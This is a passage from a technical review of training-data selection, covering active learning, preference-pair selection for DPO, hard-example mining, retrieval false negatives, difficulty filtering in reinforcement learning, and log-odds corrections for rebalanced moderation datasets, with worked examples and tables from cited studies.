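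*On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) repeated the successor test with three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on four text datasets. It used three selection methods: uncertainty sampling, Core-Set, and BADGE, which selects examples that are both uncertain and different from one another. This gave 72 combinations in which one model chose the data and another trained on it. Each run continued to 1,500 labels. The table shows how often the successor did significantly worse or better than with random data, first over the whole run and then without the first 500 labels.

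| Method | Worse | No clear difference | Better | Worse after 500 labels | No clear difference after 500 | Better after 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 11 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| Core-Set | 4 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| BADGE | 2 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| All | 17 | 15 | 40 | 5 | 11 | 56 |

Reuse worked better when the two models would have chosen similar examples in a similar order, although the correlation was weak on some datasets. The selection method affected this similarity more than the choice of models did. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that the models end up with nearly the same decision boundary. BADGE samples along the whole boundary from the start, whereas uncertainty sampling covers one part at a time, and different models start with different parts. With enough labels it covers the whole boundary too, which would explain why it caught up.

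### Reuse with importance weights

Importance weights seem to make any actively chosen sample reusable. In importance-weighted active learning, the algorithm requests each example's label with a known probability above zero. The weighted sample therefore gives an unbiased estimate of any model's error, and Beygelzimer and colleagues, who invented the method, claimed that other models could reuse the sample for this reason.

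van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, show that unbiased estimates are not enough. The weights restore each region's share of the total, but they cannot add detail to a region with few labels. In their example, the data form four groups on a line, labelled +, −, + and − in that order. The two middle groups are large, and each outer group holds 1% of the data. A linear classifier does best with a boundary between the two large groups and has to get the outer ones wrong, so when it chooses the data, most of the labels come from the middle. An SVM that can draw curved boundaries could classify all four groups correctly, but it needs labels from the edges.

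Suppose a pool of 10,000 examples includes 200 from the outer groups. A random sample of 500 would contain about ten of them. If the active learner selects each of the 200 with probability 1%, it will get about two, each with a weight of 100. Their expected total weight is 200, which is correct, but about 13% of the time there will be no outer examples to weight. In van Tulder and Loog's experiment, the SVM did worse with the weighted active sample than with a random one, especially when there were few labels.

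They also tried four public datasets, using a linear classifier to choose the data and training six other classifiers on it. On a handwriting dataset, the weighted sample was better than random data for one SVM and about as good for another, while plain uncertainty sampling was much worse. On simulated medical data, however, the weighted sample did worse, and removing the weights improved the results. Van Tulder and Loog conclude that no actively chosen sample can be reusable by every model, because selection has to neglect some regions and some model almost always needs them.

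### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in these studies are now obsolete. Modern language models learn far more in pretraining, but active selection still doesn't consistently beat random selection. In Silcock and Löwe's 2026 trials, uncertainty sampling beat random selection on news articles and lost to it on hate speech. *ALPET* (2025) tested many selection methods for identifying Wikipedia sentences that need a citation, in languages with little labelled data. Three methods never beat random selection. Some of the others did, often only marginally, and which ones did varied with the language and the number of labels.

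Active selection also worked well in two other studies. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) concerns models that score each step in a chain of reasoning. Further training on 256,000 actively selected examples gave clearly better results than training on the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million. The selected examples were harder, since the loss on them stayed higher during training, but the model could evidently learn from them. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), a large model produces training data for a small one. Uncertainty sampling, using the small model's loss on its own output, guided this process best. BADGE, which had done so well in the successor tests, was not much better than random selection.

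### Choosing which preference pairs to label

Developers often train language models on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the pairs to make the preferred kind of response more probable. Generating responses is cheap compared with having people judge them, so there is a good case for choosing carefully which pairs to label. (Filtering pairs by difficulty after labelling is a form of hard-example mining.)

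*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the responses. The active method chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the response pairs for which the model's own implied scores differed most. Other AI models judged the responses in place of people. The table covers training on harmlessness with the two stronger judges, and gives the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model to its starting version. Each figure is an average of three runs.

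| Model | Skywork judge, random | Skywork judge, active | GPT-5-mini judge, random | GPT-5-mini judge, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Active selection also took 20 times as long per round, about 181 seconds compared with 9. The extra time may matter little where people do the labelling, but here active selection did not improve these scores.

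Active selection did have one benefit with two other judges. Some of the randomly trained models collapsed under these judges, and one ended up returning only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%. Under one of the two judges, Gemma-2B's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points on average with random selection but did not fall with active selection. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

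*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) got much better results from active selection. Thirty language models responded to each prompt. A reward model, retrained as new labels arrived, estimated the quality of each response and how uncertain that estimate was. The two best selection rules chose pairs that probably differed a lot in quality. One picked the pair with the highest plausible probability that the first response was better than the second. These rules consistently beat random selection and a rule that picked the most uncertain comparison, and they matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

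A preference for large differences can't alone explain why the two studies disagree, since the method Oh and colleagues tested also favoured large differences. The pool of responses may matter more. Oh and colleagues suggest that when the current model writes all the responses, even random pairs are informative. Choosing pairs carefully can help more when the responses come from 30 models of varying quality, although neither study isolates this factor.

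Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose all the pairs before collecting any labels. They look for the sampling distribution *D* that minimises tr(*I* Σ*D*⁻¹), where Σ*D* measures how much the chosen comparisons reveal about each direction in which the model's parameters could change, and *I* measures how much each direction affects the model's responses. This quantity is large when the comparisons reveal little about directions that strongly affect the responses. They prove that it governs how far the trained model falls short of the best one, but the proof assumes that the model class contains the truth, as MacKay's argument did.

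In their tests, the designed samples beat arbitrary pairs. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews with 175 labelled pairs, and Pythia-2.8B on 50% or 60% of a pool of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Both models are small and old, and labelling half the pool is a lot for a method meant to save labels.

Active selection can therefore save a lot of labelling, but these studies give developers no reliable way to predict whether it will on a new task. Lowell and colleagues point out that checking requires a fairly large random sample, which defeats the purpose of labelling fewer examples. Most of the evidence also comes from simulations that hide the labels of an existing dataset and reveal them on request. Margatina and Aletras argue that these simulations may understate the gains on real data. They could also overstate the savings, because they treat every label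 as equally expensive, when examples that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too.

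## Mining examples a model gets wrong

Unlike active learning, which chooses unlabelled examples to label, hard-example mining starts with labelled data. Developers train a model, compute its loss on every example, and either keep only the examples with the highest losses or give them extra weight. They then retrain the model and repeat.

The developers hope to find examples that the model could learn but hasn't yet. However, the loss can also be high because the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the label, or because the label is wrong. In those cases, more training on the example doesn't help and may be harmful. Developers can't identify the cause from the loss alone.

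### Mining in object detection

In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio trained a face detector on all the faces they had and a small set of background patches. They searched further images for false alarms, added these to the background set and retrained the detector. Shrivastava and colleagues note that Felzenszwalb and colleagues later proved that a version of this procedure for support vector machines (SVMs) reaches the same solution as training on the whole dataset.

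The result holds because an SVM's loss is exactly zero for any example that lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Leaving such examples out does not change the trained model, so mining saves computation without introducing bias. Neural networks usually train on the logarithmic loss, which gets close to zero but never reaches it. Easy examples therefore still influence the final model somewhat, and dropping them changes it.

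Retraining a large network to completion after every search would also be very slow. Shrivastava and colleagues' online version of mining instead selects examples at every update. It computes the loss for about 4,000 candidate regions from two photographs and trains on the 128 with the highest losses. Before choosing the 128, it discards regions that overlap heavily with a higher-loss region, so that one mistake doesn't count several times.

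Earlier training recipes had fixed the share of objects in each batch at 25%, and accuracy fell by about 3 points without that rule. Online mining made the rule unnecessary, because if the network did poorly on a class, the losses on that class would rise until mining selected examples of it. On a standard collection of photographs, mining raised one network's mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, by 2.4 points.

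Focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for the same imbalance between objects and background, keeps every example but shrinks the influence of the easy ones. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the true label, the loss is

FL(*p*) = −(1 − *p*)^γ × ln *p*.

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary logarithmic loss. With γ = 2, a common choice, an example with *p* = 0.9 keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, and one with *p* = 0.2 keeps 64%.

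These methods suit object detection. A person can usually see whether a patch contains a face or a car, so most high losses probably come from things the network could still learn. Labels are less clear in many other tasks, where a high loss is weaker evidence of this.

### When the input does not determine the label

In the chat service, a calibrated classifier, whose estimates match the true rates, gives each of the 900 borderline messages a 20% chance of being harmful. The 180 harmful ones therefore have much higher losses than the 720 benign ones. If the developers mine only examples with a loss above 1, they keep only the harmful messages, and retraining on those would raise the classifier's estimate from the correct 20% to nearly 100%.

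In a second round of mining, the benign messages would now have the high losses, and the developers would collect all 720. If they add these to the first 180, as Sung and Poggio did with their false alarms, they have the full 900 again and the estimate returns to 20%. If they replace the old set with the new one, the estimate falls to nearly zero. Shrivastava and colleagues report that with models other than SVMs, developers usually run the procedure only once, which in this example would leave them with the 180 harmful messages.

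Online mining changes the model a little at a time, so the estimate moves gradually. While the estimate is below 50%, harmful messages have higher losses than benign ones, so a rule that trains on the few highest-loss messages in each batch picks harmful ones and pushes the estimate up. Above 50%, the rule picks benign ones and pushes it down. The estimate therefore hovers around 50%, whether the true rate is 20% or 5%. The self-correction that Shrivastava and colleagues describe keeps either class from being neglected, but it doesn't restore the classes' true proportions.

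Focal loss distorts the estimate less. With γ = 2 and a true rate of 20%, the average focal loss is lowest when the model predicts about 37%. This is still below 50%, so a classifier that flags messages above 50% makes the same decisions. But if the company sends every message with more than a 30% chance of harm to a human reviewer, the reviewers will receive all 900 borderline messages instead of none. The formula determines the size of the shift, so developers can convert 37% back to 20%, provided the model is flexible enough to have reached the minimum. They cannot recover the true rate from the 180 mined messages alone.

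### How label errors accumulate

Suppose that reviewers have labelled 10,000 messages as harmful or benign and got 2% of them wrong. A model gives the right answer 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. Of the 200 mislabelled messages, the model gets 190 right and so disagrees with their labels. Of the 9,800 correctly labelled messages, it gets 490 wrong. The model and the labels therefore disagree on 680 messages, of which 190 are mislabelled. Selecting the model's apparent mistakes has raised the rate of label errors from 2% to 28%.

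The more accurate the model, the larger the share of mined examples with wrong labels. If the model were right 99% of the time, it would disagree with 198 wrong labels and 98 correct ones, so 67% of its apparent mistakes would be the reviewers' mistakes. Ranking by loss can raise this share further, because the highest losses belong to examples where the model is confident and the label contradicts it. Focal loss doesn't prevent this, because an example whose wrong label the model gives a probability of 1% keeps 98% of its ordinary loss.

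The calculation assumes that label errors are scattered at random. If the reviewers consistently mistake a certain kind of joke for a threat, a model trained on their labels will probably learn the same mistake. Its predictions will then match the wrong labels, so its losses on those messages will be low. A network can also memorise scattered errors in its training data, which is a good reason to compute losses on held-out examples.

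This concentration of errors also helps with correcting the labels. By rechecking the 680 disagreements, less than 7% of the data, reviewers would find 190 of the 200 errors. Mining is a sensible way to choose which labels to recheck, as long as reviewers do so before the model trains on them.

### Matches labelled as non-matches

Search offers a well-measured case of this problem. A dense retriever turns queries and passages of text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. For each query, its training data contain a passage that matches and several that don't. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, give the usual loss for one query as

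L = −ln [exp(*s*⁺/τ) / Σ exp(*s*/τ)].

*s* is the similarity between the query and a passage, *s*⁺ is its value for the match, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the match and all the non-matches. The loss is small when the match is much more similar to the query than any non-match is.

Randomly chosen non-matches are usually so irrelevant that the model learns little from them. Developers therefore look for hard negatives, which are passages labelled as non-matching that the model rates as very similar to a match. Wischounig and colleagues compare retrievers on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries, using the average across queries of one divided by the rank of the first correct result. Retrievers trained with other queries' matches as negatives scored 0.261. Choosing negatives that shared words with the query raised the score to 0.299. ANCE, which repeatedly searches the collection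 with the latest version of the retriever and uses the top-ranked unlabelled passages as negatives, reached 0.330.

An unlabelled passage may still match the query. MS MARCO's assessors saw only a few passages for each query and were asked to pick out the relevant ones. Nobody judged the rest of the collection, and training treats all of it as non-matching. This assumption is almost always right for a passage drawn at random, but often wrong for one that a good retriever ranks near the top. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate from the developers of RocketQA, another retriever, that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages are matches.

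The loss makes these false negatives especially harmful. Training pushes each negative away from the query in proportion to its share of the sum, exp(*s*/τ)/Σ exp(*s*/τ). The passages most similar to the query, including the unlabelled matches, get the strongest push.

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, looked for false negatives in seven training datasets with about 680,000 queries in total. One query asks which park contains the Wild Beast (a roller coaster) and a 20-acre water park. The dataset lists a passage about the water park as a negative, although the passage names the park. To find such cases, they gave GPT-4o-mini each query with its known matches and up to 25 hard negatives, and asked whether any of the negatives were relevant. The more expensive GPT-4o then rechecked every query GPT-4o-mini flagged. The first pass cost about $300 and the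 second about $3,000.

The paper's text gives the share of affected MS MARCO queries as up to 56%, but its table lists 326,301 out of 485,823, or 67%. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, an earlier version of the paper, contains the same two figures. By the table's counts, the share was 33% in Natural Questions, 6% in HotpotQA and 3% in SciDocsRR.

All of these figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Three people checked 670 query–passage pairs without seeing the models' answers. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.39 and with GPT-4o-mini 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the flagged passages were clearly not matches. For example, when a query asked which of two named magazines was about food, GPT-4o accepted passages about two other food magazines. Other queries, such as "name meaning yin and yang", were so vague that many passages could count as answers, so Thakur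 and colleagues dropped queries with more than seven flagged passages.

They then compared ways to handle the false negatives. The table gives average scores for two retrievers, one built on the small E5 model and one on the larger Qwen2.5-7B. BEIR is a set of 16 search tasks, and AIR-Bench covers five specialised fields such as law and finance. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

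| Training data | E5, BEIR | E5, AIR-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.508 | 0.368 | 0.504 | 0.348 |
| Affected queries removed | 0.506 | 0.364 | not tested | not tested |
| Only the false negatives removed | 0.511 | 0.374 | 0.502 | 0.348 |
| False negatives relabelled as matches | 0.515 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.365 |

Removing every affected query made E5 slightly worse, which is unsurprising because it discarded two-thirds of MS MARCO. Removing only the false negatives helped E5 a little but did not help Qwen2.5-7B. Relabelling them as relevant did best in every column of the results. It stops the model from learning that relevant passages are irrelevant, and it adds matches for queries that had little more than one each.

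The gains are small, and not every task improved. E5's score on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, fell from 0.391 to 0.367 after relabelling. Thakur and colleagues also trained E5 to imitate the scores of a slower model that reads the query and the passage together. Training on these scores did about as well as relabelling on BEIR (0.514) and better on AIR-Bench (0.401).

Hard negatives still helped after relabelling removed the false ones. On the relabelled data, increasing the number of hard negatives per query from one to nine raised E5's BEIR score from 0.504 to 0.518.

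Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, used a finer rule and a freely available model, Qwen3-32B. The model copies out the part of each passage that answers the query, or reports that there isn't one, then ranks the extracts by how well they answer. *ARHN* relabels a negative as a match if it ranks above the known match, removes it if it contains some answer but ranks below the match, and keeps it as a negative if it contains no answer. This avoids forcing a yes-or-no label on partly relevant passages. For example, one query in MS MARCO asks for normal glaucoma numbers. The labelled match gives an eye pressure of 12 to 21, and two of the negatives give a similar range, 10 to 21.

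On BEIR, E5 scored 0.521 with both relabelling and removal, 0.511 with relabelling alone and 0.510 with removal alone. The 0.511 may be a mistake, because the scores for relabelling alone match, on all 16 tasks and to three decimal places, those that Thakur and colleagues had reported for removing the passages flagged by GPT-4o-mini. With a larger retriever, the combination scored 0.554, only slightly higher than relabelling alone (0.551) and unchanged data (0.546).

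Corrections by a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, lowered E5's score to 0.501, from 0.508 with no corrections. Out of every ten negatives, Qwen3-8B relabelled 3.1 as matches and removed 3.9, while Qwen3-32B relabelled 1.6 and removed 2.2. Yet the two models' agreement with human judges was fairly similar, at 0.31 and 0.37. A seemingly small difference between labelling models can therefore decide whether cleaning helps, so developers who want to clean mined data need to test the cleaned set by training on it.

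### Difficult preference pairs

The same problem is harder to solve with preference data, because it is often unclear which of two responses is better. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that some pairs are too difficult for the model being trained and make it worse, even when their labels are correct.

They measured difficulty with the DPO loss. For a prompt *x* with a preferred response *y*₁ and a rejected response *y*₂, let

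Δ = β × [ln(π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*)) − ln(π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*))],

where π is the trained model's probability for a response, π₀ is the starting model's, and β is a constant. Δ is large when training has made the preferred response much more probable relative to the rejected one. The loss is −ln σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), so it is high when Δ is small or negative.

Gao and colleagues split the dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half and computed its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the results, so every pair had a difficulty score from models that had never trained on it. The scores seem to reflect a fairly stable property of the pairs. In 40 runs with four models and different training subsets, the models learned to get 300 test pairs right in similar orders. Pairs learned later tended to have higher held-out losses, with a correlation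 above 0.92 for each model.

The main experiment used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller, cleaner Argilla-7K. Each model trained on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easy to difficult, or on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. A reward model compared the trained models' responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. For all four models and both datasets, training on only the easy pairs gave better results than training on all of them. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. The order of the pairs made little difference once the difficult ones were removed.

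To test whether wrong labels were the cause, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of Argilla-7K and trained one model, Mistral-7B, on the result. Performance still fell. This rules out that most difficult pairs have reversed labels, but not much more. If 28% of them were reversed, as in the example of the 680 disagreements, flipping them all would correct 28% of the labels and make the other 72% wrong.

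In a second, more informative test, Gao and colleagues used UltraFeedback and flipped only the labels that a separate reward model judged to be wrong. Mistral-7B's win rate on a standard benchmark rose from 12.5% to 13.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 15.9%. Training on the easiest half of the data instead raised them to 28.9% and 25.3%. That half favoured longer responses, which judges tend to like, but a large gain remained after adjusting for length. Reversed labels therefore seem to explain little of the damage. Neither test covers pairs whose responses are about equally good. Flipping the label on such a pair doesn't make it more informative, and human reviewers may well disagree about which response is better.

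Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7K, with the pairs ordered from easy to difficult. The fitted win rate peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and after 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Label errors don't depend on model size, so the later peak for the larger model supports their explanation, although larger models might also tolerate bad labels better. The evidence comes from one family of models and one small dataset.

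Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest Δ. Since the loss rises as Δ falls, by this formula these are the pairs with the highest loss, which Gao and colleagues discard.

Qi and colleagues argue that a pair's influence on DPO training is proportional to σ(−Δ). This factor is close to zero when Δ is large, so a pair that the model already gets right by a wide margin teaches it little. The factor is one half at Δ = 0 and rises towards 1 as Δ becomes more negative. A negative Δ means that the model prefers the response labelled as rejected. Qi and colleagues set negative values aside in their argument as undesirable, but their method ranks pairs by the signed value of Δ and so selects these pairs first. Label errors would be most concentrated among them. The argument also concerns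 the model being trained, whereas their Δ comes from a different model. For the model being trained, Δ is zero for every pair at the start of DPO, because the model has not yet changed from its starting point.

The results are nevertheless fairly good. In the table, the first three columns give length-adjusted win rates for an 8-billion-parameter model after DPO. The last three give the accuracy of a small reward model on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

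| Dataset | Win rate, smallest Δ (10%) | Win rate, random 10% | Win rate, all data | Accuracy, smallest Δ (10%) | Accuracy, random 10% | Accuracy, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

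The selected pairs beat a random 10% throughout, by about one point in win rate. On Skywork, even the random 10% beat the full dataset, so part of the apparent gain there comes from using less data. On three of the four datasets, the reward models did better with all the data.

Selection also lowered scores on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, which the averages don't show. The reward model trained on selected Skywork pairs scored 61% on these questions, compared with 63% for random pairs and 84% for the full dataset. For RLHFlow, the figures were 70%, 76% and 77%. The selected pairs also had longer responses than average. Choosing the longest 10% of Skywork pairs gave about a quarter as much improvement over random selection, so length explains only part of the improvement.

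### Whether the two studies measure the same difficulty

Both studies rank pairs by the same formula, but they apply it to different models. Gao and colleagues use models trained on half of the dataset being ranked, usually of the same kind as the model they later train, so their score reflects what that kind of model can learn from that data. Qi and colleagues use a single Llama-3 model that had already had extensive preference training, then train other models on the pairs that are difficult for it. Because the Llama-3 model is already well trained, a pair that is difficult for it may contain a subtle distinction or a questionable label.

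The rankings probably still overlap a good deal. Qi and colleagues got similar results when they computed Δ with Gemma or Tulu models instead of Llama. Gao and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking was somewhat useful for training a 7-billion-parameter model, although the larger model's own ranking worked better. Nobody has reported how much the two methods' rankings overlap on the same dataset.

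The studies also make different comparisons. Gao and colleagues show that training on the easiest half of the pairs works better than training on all of them, and Qi and colleagues show that training on the hardest tenth works better than training on a random tenth. These results can both be true if informative pairs improve a small training set while bad pairs accumulate and do harm over a long training run. The models differ too. Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments began with a version of Llama 3.1 that had received broader training than the models in the other study, and a more capable model should cope with harder pairs, by Gao and colleagues' account.

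Qi and colleagues also tested the rival method from Gao and colleagues. Reward models trained on the pairs it selected were slightly more accurate on all four datasets than those trained on random pairs, but its length-adjusted win rates after DPO were no better than those of random selection. However, Qi and colleagues used it to select only 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues recommend about half and warn that a very small share leaves only the simplest pairs. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as favouring pairs on which a reward model is certain, which is not part of Gao and colleagues' procedure. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the method performs when used as Gao and colleagues propose.

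One of Qi and colleagues' results suggests that the very hardest pairs make poor training data. On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 pairs, training on the hardest 10% gave a reward-model accuracy of 70.6% and the hardest 15% gave 71.1%, but the hardest 5% gave only 62.8%. Five per cent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the 10% of Skywork that gave an accuracy of 75.9%. A shortage of data therefore probably doesn't explain the drop, though it can't be ruled out without a random 5% for comparison. A high concentration of wrong or arbitrary labels among the very hardest pairs would produce the same pattern.

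Active-learning results for preference pairs support the same conclusion. Melikidze and colleagues' best rules chose pairs of responses that were likely to differ a lot in quality, and these did better than a rule that chose the most uncertain comparisons. On this evidence, discarding the hardest pairs is safer than training on them alone. The share to discard varies with the model and the dataset, so it has to be found through trial runs.

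### Problems that are too hard for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries to answer problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. In a common form of this training, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt counts as good or bad depending on how its reward compares with the average for that problem. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

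The value of a problem therefore depends on the model's current success rate *p*. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of the rewards is *p*(1 − *p*). It peaks at 0.25 when *p* = 50%, and falls to 0.09 at 10% and 0.01 at 1%. Suppose the model attempts each problem eight times. At a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time (0.99⁸). At 50%, all eight have the same outcome less than 1% of the time. Choosing the problems that the model fails most often would waste most of the computation, so favouring problems of middling difficulty makes more sense.

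This choice has to be repeated during training. A problem with a 1% success rate today may reach 50% after the model has learned from easier ones, and one that is useful now may soon become trivial. Shrivastava and colleagues' method also recomputes its selection as the model changes, but it lacks the upper limit on difficulty that a reinforcement-learning filter needs.

An upper limit on difficulty also removes many faulty problems. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no reward, so the problem looks impossibly hard. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 problems have a wrong key, and the model never solves another 300 that are merely difficult. Faulty problems are then 2% of the full set but 40% of the 500 with no successes. Selecting the hardest problems would collect the faulty ones. Dropping every problem with no successes would remove them, along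 with the 300 that a better model might have learned from.

The filter fails when an incorrect answer key matches a mistake the model often makes. If the model makes that mistake half the time, its measured success rate is 50%. The problem then looks ideal for training, and each reward makes the mistake more likely.

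## Rare harms and altered class proportions

Harmful content is rare in most real traffic. Among user prompts that OpenAI sampled while building a moderation classifier, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*). At those rates, 10,000 randomly chosen prompts would include about four examples of self-harm and two of hateful threats, too few to train on. Developers therefore make harmful content a much larger share of the training set than of the traffic, which can make the classifier overstate the chance of harm. Whether it does, and how to correct it, depends on how the developers found the extra examples.

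### Why extra positives help

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) addresses the same problem in research on war. Of its 303,814 records, each covering one pair of countries in one year, only 1,042 (0.34%) were wars. In logistic regression, a record to which the model gives probability *p* contributes information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.01 when *p* is 1% and 0.09 when *p* is 10%. With a rare event, nearly every *p* is far below 50%, and a model with any predictive power gives higher values to the actual wars. A war therefore usually adds more information than a year of peace. King and Zeng estimate that researchers adding a new variable could save about 99% of the nonfixed costs by collecting it for all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs.

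A moderation team has no list of harmful messages, so it has to search for them using keywords, user reports or an earlier classifier. The usual correction for altered class proportions assumes that the team had such a list, as historians do for wars.

### The log-odds correction

Suppose developers keep each harmful message with probability *a*₁ and each benign one with probability *a*₀, whatever the message says. By Bayes' rule, for messages with input *x*,

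odds of harm in the sample = odds of harm in the population × *a*₁/*a*₀.

Taking logarithms gives *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *b*, where *f* is the log-odds of harm in the population, *g* is the log-odds in the sample, and *b* = ln(*a*₁/*a*₀). Every message's log-odds shift by the same amount, so the developers can subtract *b* from the classifier's output. If they don't know *a*₁ and *a*₀, they can calculate *b* from the harmful share in the population, π, and in the sample, *s*:

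*b* = ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] − ln[π/(1 − π)].

If sampling by class raises the harmful share from 2.8% to 27.5%, *b* is −0.97 + 3.55 = 2.58, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 13. A score of 0.5 then means even odds in the sample but odds of 1 to 13 in real traffic, or a 7% chance of harm. A company would need a threshold of 0.93 to flag only messages that are more likely harmful than not. If it sent every message scoring above 0.3 to human reviewers, they would receive every message with more than about a 3% chance of harm.

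The correction is exact for the chat service's balanced set of 280 harmful and 280 benign messages, in which borderline messages appeared to be harmful 90% of the time. For this set, *b* is 3.55, and subtracting it from the log-odds restores the true figure of 20%.

Because the shift is the same for every message, it doesn't change their order. A team that reviews the 100 highest-scoring messages each day can ignore it. The correction matters when someone reads the score as a probability or sets a threshold in advance.

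### Sets chosen by input

The chat service's 400 labelled messages have the same class proportions as this example, 27.5% harmful against 2.8% in the traffic, but the correction would be wrong for them. The developers chose those messages by group and labelled a random third of the borderline ones, so the 20% harmful rate that a classifier learns from those is already correct. Subtracting 2.58 from the log-odds would lower the estimate to 1.9%, or 17 harmful borderline messages in the traffic, when there are 180.

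The same derivation covers both cases if *b* can vary with the input:

*b*(*x*) = ln[P(selected | harmful, *x*) / P(selected | benign, *x*)].

Under sampling by class, *b*(*x*) is the same constant everywhere. Under selection by input, it is ln(⅓ ÷ ⅓) = 0 for the borderline messages, and the other two groups contain only one class each. King and Zeng likewise note that random selection within classes needs a special model, while random selection within categories of the inputs does not. Developers can't tell from the class proportions which kind of selection was used, so they need a record of how they selected the examples.

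Selection sometimes depends on the inputs in only one class. King and Zeng give the example of comparing all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients also differ in having sought care and found the right specialist. A chat company would make the same mistake if it took its harmful messages from user reports and its benign ones from random traffic. If people report insults from strangers more often than insults from friends, the classifier may learn to treat messages between strangers as suspicious. Here *b*(*x*) varies in a way that nobody has recorded. The company could instead take its benign examples from reported messages that reviewers had cleared, but the classifier would then be valid only for reported messages.

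The log-odds correction can fail when the added examples are artificial. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested several rebalancing methods, including SMOTE, which creates new rare-class examples by interpolating between real ones. It used five datasets in which the common class was 1.9 to 70 times as frequent as the rare one. The more heavily the rare class was oversampled, the less accurate the models' probabilities became. The correction fixed the probabilities of models trained after discarding common-class examples, but it failed after SMOTE because the artificial examples had changed what the rare class looked like. Harmful messages written by a language model probably cause the same problem, since they are unlikely to match what real users write.

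Developers can also recalibrate the scores with Platt scaling, a common method that fits a logistic curve to convert a classifier's scores into probabilities. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, show that the method may be suitable after developers discard common-class examples if it could also have calibrated a model trained on the full data. Developers who use it therefore still need to check the probabilities.

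### Local case-control sampling

Even when developers sample by class alone, the correction depends on the model being able to represent the true log-odds. In *Local case-control sampling*, Fithian and Hastie (2013) invented an example to show what happens when it can't. Half the population eats oatmeal, and a tenth has a family history of a rare disease. Oatmeal raises the risk from 1.8% to 27% for people with the family history and lowers it from 0.7% to 0.005% for everyone else. The model can only give oatmeal the same effect in both groups.

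The estimated odds ratio of disease for oatmeal is about 4 when the model is fitted to the whole population, but 0.44 when it is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which makes oatmeal appear protective. Subtracting *b* doesn't correct this reversal, because it changes only the model's constant term. The estimate reverses because a logistic fit depends most on cases where the probability is near 50%. In the full population, only oatmeal eaters with a family history are close to that level. In the balanced sample, people with neither risk factor have about a one-in-four chance of being sick, so the group in which oatmeal is protective has much more influence on the fit.

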